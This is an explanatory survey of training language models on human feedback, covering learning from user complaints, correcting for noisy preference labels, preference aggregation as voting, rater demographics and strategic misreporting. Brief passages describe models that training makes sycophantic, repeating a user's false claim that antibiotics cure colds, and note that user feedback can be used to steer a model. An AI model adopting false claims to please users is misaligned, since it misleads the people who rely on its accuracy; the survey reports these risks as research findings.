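A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers planted the errors. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about mathematics and code, and introduced faults such as a reversed cause and effect or the wrong software library. The kappa in this experiment was 0.81. Complaints raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. In the 205 cases where only the large model's informed revision removed the error, the judge chose it 55% of the time and the faulty revision 39% of the time. But when the planted error was the only difference between the original answer and its copy, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. The judge could evidently detect these errors, but did so less reliably when a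 rewrite changed many other things, especially style.

An AI judge can therefore overlook a correction that a user asked for, which casts some doubt on the negative results. In Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a reward model scored the informed answer above the one from scratch 19% of the time when the complaint was hidden, and 48% when it was included. Hiding the complaint explains most of the shortfall from 50%, but even with it included, the informed answers did only about as well as those from scratch. A biased judge also doesn't easily explain the drop on WildBench, because a similar AI judge scored MT-Bench, where complaints mostly helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but they have not tested this.

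### Training directly on a reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models on users' follow-up messages without first labelling the messages or having a judge score the answers. Their method works because a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply. They call it self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) because the model learns from its own reaction to the reply.

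Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user then complains that they wanted only YES or NO. The developer inserts this complaint into the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message which should guide the answer. The model does not write a new answer. It goes through its old one and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known about the complaint. Each token then gets a score, called its advantage:

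advantage = log(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

When the complaint is added to the model's context, "YES" remains likely, but the words after it do not. If the probability of the comma falls from 50% to 5%, for example, its advantage is log(0.1), or −2.3. Training makes tokens with negative advantages less likely and tokens with positive advantages more likely. The model therefore learns to stop after "YES", whereas a thumbs down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part. An unrelated reply changes the probabilities very little. When the user moved on from an email the model had drafted to a multiplication problem, the advantages were close to zero.

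The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 replies from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations with many complaints and corrections. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed its instructions. The IFEval gain is small, but it does not depend on an AI judge, as the AlpacaEval gain does. Training on a random sample of WildChat conversations produced smaller gains, and the score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on those prompts. The answers in this data came from older OpenAI models, so many complaints were about text that the Qwen models might never have written. Training on a model's own conversations could work better.

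SDPO cannot check whether the user is right. If a user insists that antibiotics cure colds, and the model agrees after reading this, training will make the model more likely to repeat the claim to people who never insisted on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under idealised assumptions the method maximises the satisfaction of the user who replied, which is not the same as accuracy. They also warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model.

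Jin and colleagues use complaints more conventionally. Their model rewrites an answer in light of the user's complaint, and they then use a form of DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model also receives a short profile of the user's tastes, which an AI model compiles from earlier conversations. For each request that drew no complaint, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model that is also given the profile picks the best and the worst for training.

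They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. For the first column below, an AI judge compared each model's answer with ChatGPT's original answer and estimated which one that particular user would prefer.

| Training | Wins on real users' requests | Wins on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites using complaints | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without profiles | 47.9% | 77.0% |
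| Reward model with profiles | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Training the model on answers rewritten from scratch, without using complaints, gained nearly 14 points on real users' requests, and using the complaints added about 6 more. The complaints added only half a point on AlpacaEval, so the model seems to have learned more from them about individual users' tastes than about good answers in general. Ten human judges preferred the complaint-trained model to the untrained one 73% of the time, but they did not compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch.

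The complaints also needed heavy filtering. When the researchers stopped using reward models to discard poor examples, the gain on real users' requests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Some of the noise may have arisen because they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama, so a complaint could refer to a fault that was no longer there. If AI judges overlook corrections, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, the filter may also discard some of the best examples.

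### When a complaint teaches more than a thumbs down

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much detailed feedback helps by varying the information the model received about a planted error. Telling the model only that it was wrong is roughly equivalent to giving a thumbs down.

| What the model was told | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
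| That the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Detail helped the small model much more, presumably because the large one could find most of the errors by itself. The feedback in this experiment was always correct, as it was when Jin and colleagues trained a model on simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in a mathematical solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, although these users never gave the right answer. But the simulated users' objections came from careful human annotations, and real users are less reliable.

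A user's complaint may be correct but not apply to anyone else. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, but most people who ask for pasta do not want that. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model split real users' messages into separate points and sort them. Of these points, 19% were corrections that any good answer to the request would need, 43% were preferences that suited some situations, and 38% offered nothing usable. Their system, SLIFT, changes the model's default behaviour only in response to the corrections, and trains a separate component to decide when a preference applies.

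On a test with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO raised it only to 49.6. With real feedback, another model's win rate on new requests from real users rose by only about one point. One reason may be that simulated users gave usable feedback more often. By an AI annotator's count, 97% of the simulated tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with only 50% of the real ones.

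Users must also be able to see whether the model succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small AI agents that worked by day and trained each night on the tasks that users seemed happy with. In one setting, customers could read the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had carried out their request. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the tasks it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

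In a simulated shop, users knew what the agent had bought, but their polite thanks for failed attempts still misled one version of the system, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, then declined because clear verdicts were scarce. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with more failures among their training examples performed worse by the end (rank correlation −0.81).

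A complaint is therefore most useful when the user can see the result, names a real fault, and would want the same correction for anyone who asked. "This code needs the json library" meets all three conditions. When the user is mistaken, a detailed complaint does more specific damage than a thumbs down. A thumbs down on a correct answer about colds makes that answer a little less likely, but a user who insists that antibiotics work on colds also gives the model a false claim to replace it with.

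## How much random error can human feedback contain?

Human feedback can contain a lot of random error and still teach a model which answers people prefer, as long as the developer collects enough of it and the errors don't concentrate on particular kinds of answer. The error rate is hard to measure because most comparisons have no known correct answer. Researchers instead measure how often two people choose the same answer, or how often one person makes the same choice twice.

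### How often people agree

Two raters who chose at random would agree on half of all comparisons. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves about as often, at 73%, ranging from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. Their agreement reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that raters who had taken no screening test agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had selected the most prolific of these workers for how well they wrote rather than how well they judged answers.

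Agreement also depends on the question raters answer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed on 62% of comparisons. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69% and 67%, presumably because they no longer had to weigh one against the other.

Some agreement rates look worse than they are because raters had more than two options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), two raters picked the same best answer out of four 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, but chance agreement was 25%. Ties also make agreement rates harder to interpret. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one person declared a tie and the other did not.

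People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

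*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar instability in two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

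These inconsistencies were not all random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the participants gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the rest. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless raters also tend to be lenient, their errors will not cancel out.

### Why disagreement is not an error rate

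Suppose that each comparison has one correct choice, and that each judgement misses it with probability e, independently of the others. Two judgements then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An error rate of 20% would give the 68% agreement found in the three-day test. The 72% agreement among the summary raters corresponds to an error rate of about 17%, and 63% agreement corresponds to about 25%.

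However, the formula also gives 72% if no rater makes a mistake and 17% sincerely prefer the other answer in each pair. Collecting more votes doesn't show which explanation is right. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Independent errors at a rate of 17% would give 78%, but so would a sincere split of 83% to 17%.

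*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two datasets with several raters per comparison. It set aside cases in which every rater had at most a slight preference. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.27 and 0.39, respectively.

The researchers attributed over 75% of these disagreements at least partly to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Mistakes in the answers, which one rater may notice and another miss, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The disagreement rate therefore overestimates random error when raters have different tastes. It can also underestimate the total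 error, because two raters who believe the same invented fact will agree.

The amount of random error measured on one task does not carry over to another. In *FABLES* (2024), people checked claims in summaries of books they had read. Forty-six claims from the first summary came up again in the last one, and the checkers gave all 46 the same label both times. People seem to be much more consistent when they check a fact than when they judge which of two answers is better overall.

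### What random flips do to a reward

The simplest kind of noise flips each comparison with the same probability e, whatever the answers are. If p is the true share of people who prefer Answer A, the share who appear to choose it is

observed share = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

The first term counts people who prefer A and click A. The second counts people who prefer B but click A by mistake. Rearranging the formula shows that the distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e:

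observed share − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (p − 50%)

When A's reward is higher than B's by 1, p is 73%. If e is 20%, A's observed share of clicks is 64%, which fits a reward difference of about 0.57. A still appears better, as it does at any error rate below 50%. At 50% the clicks contain no information, and above that B appears better.

Noise mainly increases the amount of data needed. Random variation in a measured share falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if an error rate of e shrinks A's lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, detecting that lead equally reliably takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. A company with millions of user ratings may have enough data, but one that pays for every comparison probably can't afford the extra ones.

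But more data does not restore the size of the differences, and large differences shrink more than small ones. With 20% of comparisons flipped, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.57, while a difference of 3 becomes only 1.2. No answer can win more than 80% of the clicks, so the fitted difference never exceeds 1.4, however bad the other answer is.

The policy then changes less than it should. In the earlier example with optimisation pressure β at 2, training on the true reward raised the share of Answer A from 20% to 65%. With the shrunken reward, it rises only to 44%. The developer could compensate by increasing β, but no single value corrects both small and large reward differences.

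These calculations also suggest that a noisy comparison is usually better than none, since one with a 30% error rate still carries about 16% as much information as a perfect one. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out raters who agreed less with others did not help. They usually collected one judgement per comparison so that raters could cover more comparisons in the same time.

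### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation. Subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e turns 64% back into 73%. Training works on individual comparisons, so the same correction has to go into the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] ÷ (1 − 2e)

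At an error rate of 20%, the corrected loss weights the recorded choice by 1.33 and the opposite choice by −0.33. Suppose the rater really prefers A. The record shows A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average weight on the loss for A is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The average weight on the loss for B is 0. On average, the corrected loss therefore equals the loss from error-free data.

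The correction doesn't recover lost information, so training still needs the extra comparisons. At an error rate of 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so a single mistaken click can have a large effect.

A wrong estimate of the error rate also distorts the reward. If the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes 30%, the correction turns the 64% into 85%, and the fitted difference becomes 1.7 instead of 1. Assuming 10% gives a difference of about 0.7. The developer can't tell which rate is right from one comparison, however often people repeat it, because 64% could also be the true share with no errors.

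El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction to reinforcement learning in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. The researchers studied answers that are either right or wrong, scored by a reward that sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the learning signal shrinks to 70% of the size it would have without these errors, and the correction scales it back up.

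The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a variant of GRPO that compares rewards with their average but does not adjust for their spread.

| Model | Wrong accepted / right rejected | Perfect reward | Noisy reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% / 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% / 40% | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% / 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
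| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% / 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% / 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

For real reward models, the team estimated the error rates using a fifth of the training data, about 1,500 problems in mathematics. The correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics but by only 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs.

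Some of these gains may come from stronger training. The team used one pair of error rates for every prompt. Because the method already subtracts the group's average, the correction only multiplies every reward signal by the same number, which has the same effect as raising β. That could explain why Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones. A wrong estimate of the error rates therefore changes the strength of training but not which answers it favours. The errors in these experiments came from simulations and reward models, so the results do not show how well the correction handles human mistakes.

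### When some comparisons are harder than others

A rater is more likely to make a mistake when comparing two long technical answers than when comparing a correct answer with an obvious refusal. When error rates vary like this, a single correction cannot suit every comparison. For example, suppose that answer A's reward is higher than answer B's by 3, but the answers are so hard to judge that errors reverse 30% of choices. The fitted difference is then about 0.76, which is smaller than the fitted difference for an easy comparison with a true difference of 1 and no errors. If raters get one type of comparison wrong more than half the time, the model learns the opposite preference for that type, even when the overall error rate is low.

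Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to estimate a separate error rate for each comparison. Their method, FA-DPO, bases each estimate on the length of the two answers, how predictable they are under the policy and how far apart the policy currently ranks them. It puts the estimated rate into the flip formula and trains the policy on the result. A comparison with an estimated rate of 50% has no effect, and above 50% training can push the policy towards the answer the rater rejected.

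The team flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, then measured how often a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked pairs correctly on data without added flips.

| Labels flipped | DPO, UltraFeedback | FA-DPO, UltraFeedback | DPO, HH_Golden | FA-DPO, HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
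| 30% | 55.4% | 71.0% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO looks almost immune to noise, and on UltraFeedback it did better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. The way the researchers created the errors probably explains much of this. They scored each comparison with a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every comparison that scored above a threshold. The flips were therefore predictable, and a method that learned the rule could reverse them. No method can do that for random errors, such as a distracted person clicking the wrong button. The researchers made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but length was still part of the rule.

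The same design puts ordinary DPO at a disadvantage because the flips consistently trained it to prefer the wrong answer in certain comparisons. If flips affected every comparison equally, most labels would still favour the better answer. rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects for one overall error rate, did no better under heavy noise. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, it ranked only 47.7% of pairs correctly.

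Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the model writes. An AI judge compared models' answers after DPO training with their answers before preference training. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell only from 67% with no labels flipped to 64% with 40% of them flipped. On HH_Golden, it fell from 87% to 34% with only 10% flipped. The two datasets differ too much for any single figure to apply generally, including the earlier finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler, which Xu and colleagues cite, that a 10% increase in flips can reduce the win rate by 30%.

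### Learning from a small clean set

Expert checks or repeated judgements can provide a small set of more reliable labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to estimate how the error rate varies across answers. The method works on single answers marked good or bad, like a thumbs up or down. For each answer, it estimates the chance that people mark it bad when it is good and the chance that they mark it good when it is bad.

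The method uses these rates to work out what the true labels probably were. It then compares the recovered labels with the clean labels of similar prompts and answers, and adjusts the rates until the two sets match as closely as possible. Finally, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss, which is provably right on average if the estimated rates are right.

In each of three datasets, researchers kept 5% of the training data clean and flipped labels in the rest, with probabilities that varied from answer to answer. They measured the results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

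| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating separate rates helped much more than assuming a single one. But CleanRM's lead over the best rival was small, and several rivals had a lower mean absolute error on each dataset. The better reward model also produced a safer policy. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, an AI judge marked 79% of Qwen3-8B's responses safe after training with CleanRM, compared with 75% with the best rival and 67% without correction.

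The flips in this experiment were random, unlike those in the FA-DPO test, but their probabilities depended on a reward model's predictions, and real mistakes may not follow that pattern. The "clean" labels were the original ones, which in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. Outside an experiment, someone must decide which labels count as correct. Pan and colleagues describe a choice between an answer that offers practical help and one that offers sympathy, and treat a preference for sympathy as a possible error. If people really want different things, a small clean set would teach the model the preferences of whoever labelled it.

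### Pooling several imperfect sources

Developers can also combine feedback from several sources, such as crowdworkers, experts and AI judges. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove limits on what this can achieve. They study a learner that receives one comparison from each source in every round, and calculate its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy.

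Their method guarantees that regret is at most roughly the sum of two parts. The part due to random error grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and using four times as many sources halves it. The other part is the limit on how far a source's preferences depart from the ideal, added up over all rounds. Adding more sources with the same limit does not reduce this part, and the researchers prove that no method can avoid it in the worst case. Treating all the feedback as unbiased can lead to far more regret. With 10,000 rounds and a total departure of 30, the regret due to these departures could rise from about 30 to about 3,000, ignoring constant factors.

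The guarantee is most useful when sources are nearly always right or their departures fade over time. A steady error rate of 20% lowers a 73% preference to 64% in every round, and these departures add up to more than 900 over 10,000 rounds. The bound allows for all of them to mislead the learner, even though uniform random flips would leave the better answer ahead.

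## Whose preferences does a model learn when people disagree?

Methods that correct for error assume that each comparison has a right choice. When people honestly want different answers, there may be no right choice, but training still combines their preferences into a single reward.

Asking people the same question twice helps separate disagreement from error. If one person picks A both times and another picks B both times, they probably want different things. Someone who switches has probably made a mistake or has no firm preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, demographics and psychological traits were almost useless for predicting which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer can't simply assume that a group which often dissents is careless.

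### How the strength of a preference gets lost

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer Answer A, valuing it 0.2 more than Answer B, while 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it 2 more than A. On average, B is worth 0.68 more (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.2). But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.4 higher than B.

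Now suppose people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, so they sometimes pick the answer they like less, mostly when the difference is small. The first group picks A only 55% of the time, and the second group picks it 12% of the time. A's share of wins falls to 38% (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.12), and the reward model scores B 0.5 higher than A.

If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the optimisation pressure β is 5, the trained policy gives A 88% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second, even though people want exactly the same things in both. The results differ because how much people care can be inferred only when their choices are sometimes inconsistent. The example assumes that a difference of 2 means as much to one person as to another, which nobody can check directly.

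### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who made each judgement. They prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others. This happens because training settles when the reward model predicts the right total number of wins for each answer, and a higher reward always means more predicted wins.

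This ranking can contradict a majority. Suppose nobody makes errors, 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer A, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers B to C. Without C, A would get the highest reward. The developer's choice of which answers to show can therefore change the winner even if nobody's preferences change.

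Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention them. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the grants. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons does rank answers by their average value if people's values vary around that average in the same way for every answer. But no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has. Average value is also not always the right goal, because it can give great power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

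Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons of answers, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. A wide range can also serve as a warning, so another version judges each answer by the bottom of its range. On prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, this version preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, but it was 2 percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. The hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions rather than a conflict between groups of people,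 and detecting such a conflict would not settle whose view should prevail.

### How much value can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, people get on average a fifth of the value the best policy would give them.

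They let each person value every answer between 0 and 1 and choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, after multiplying the difference in value by a number s. A large s makes people's choices more consistent. (Gölz and colleagues write this number as β, but it has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.) If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

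Even with unlimited data, this limit is 1.08 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5 and 5 when s is 10.

To see why, suppose s is 10 and just under 5% of people value Answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group picks A almost every time, while the large group barely cares and picks it 47.5% of the time. Every answer, including A, therefore wins half its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish A from the others, although its average value is five times as high as that of any other answer.

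RLHF can do worse than this limit. If training can move the policy any distance from its starting point, the worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the limit above. If the policy must stay near its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. For example, raters might mostly compare answers with a popular Answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C. A tiny minority that loves B can make it beat C more often than A does, even if A is worth far more on average. The policy can't move far enough to give C often, so it learns to give B rather than A.

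DPO has the same weakness. Nash learning from human feedback avoids it by not fitting rewards. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the same distance of the starting model, and its distortion never exceeds the limit that applies to all methods. These results describe worst cases, including some where certain comparisons are vastly more common than others, so they don't show how much value an ordinary chatbot loses.

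### Who the raters and users are

Early developers relied on small groups of raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement. This selection removed some disagreement before training began. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's raters as largely white crowdworkers.

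Two newer public datasets drew on more people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to build Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English |
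|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

PRISM's participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Chatbot users are yet another population. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Quartz, citing an OpenAI study, reported that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from users who gave their age. Older people's share is growing, and in France and Czechia the share of messages from users aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. These figures are based on messages rather than ratings. People who press feedback buttons may differ from other users, and those who send more messages have more chances to press them.

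### What changes when other people judge

PRISM participants rated answers from 21 models, often on controversial subjects. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Rankings from as few as 100 people vary a lot by chance, so some of these differences may be noise.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people tended to choose models that suited the population better on average but suited people who were not white less well.

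People's preferences between models may vary more with age than with ethnicity or politics. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

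Demographic groups don't differ on every task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK, chose the better of two actions in described situations. Raters favoured particular traits at similar rates across all the demographic groups. Individuals can still disagree when group averages are similar.

Recruiting different raters also achieves little if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in representative samples from the same five countries, to choose among answers that reflected different values. People within each country varied widely, but the English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of their preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers with diverse values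 raised this to 60%.

A rater who wants religious comfort after a bereavement can't express that preference by choosing among four secular answers. To test whether such limited choices affect training, the researchers had an AI judge choose answers that expressed a particular value. After fine-tuning on ordinary sets of answers, models beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, as they would by chance. After fine-tuning on more varied sets, they won about 70 to 90% of the time.

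### The person who exaggerates

Once people know that a developer pools their judgements, they may get a result they prefer by misreporting them. In the Borda example, B leads because everyone ranks it above C. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below 60% and A would win. Their feedback would be manipulated, even though they are real people with real preferences.

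*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that try to maximise everyone's total value. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The paper proves that an existing method fails this test, using an example with two raters and two answers. To illustrate, suppose Ann values only practical advice and Ben values only sympathy. Answer A contains half a unit of each, and Answer B contains three quarters of a unit of advice and no sympathy.

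| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ann, claiming to dislike sympathy | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with Ann's false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The method chooses A if Ann and Ben are both honest, but B if Ann claims to dislike sympathy as much as she likes advice. This lie raises the value she actually gets from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves Ben with nothing. A method that protects whoever is worst off can be manipulated in a similar way, because Ann can pretend that A would leave her with nothing.

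In the worst case, a single rater can destroy almost all the value for everyone else. This requires the answers to have a feature that nobody really cares about. The rater claims to care about it intensely, which pulls the policy towards an answer that is slightly better for them and nearly worthless to the others.

A strategyproof training method, in which raters can't gain by lying, can serve them poorly as a group. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's classic voting theorem shows that if at least three outcomes are possible, the only deterministic strategyproof rule is to let one fixed person decide. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof form of RLHF with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total value, or 2.5% with 40 raters.

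### The median remedy

Their remedy adds assumptions and ensures only that raters gain little by lying. It describes each answer by a known list of features, such as practical advice and sympathy, and uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

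Suppose five raters give sympathy weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1. The median is 0.5 and the average is 0.34. If one of the last two claims a weight of 100, the average rises to about 20 but the median stays at 0.5. Claiming −100 would lower the median to 0.2, but that rater wants it higher. Any remaining gain from lying comes from errors in the estimates and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per rater.

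The guarantee requires that the reward be a weighted sum of features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. A real chatbot often can't, since adding sympathy makes an answer longer. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. The estimation error term in the bound on its loss grows in proportion to the number of raters, so four times as many raters would each need to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep that term constant. The developer must also know who made each comparison, and fake accounts could shift the median.

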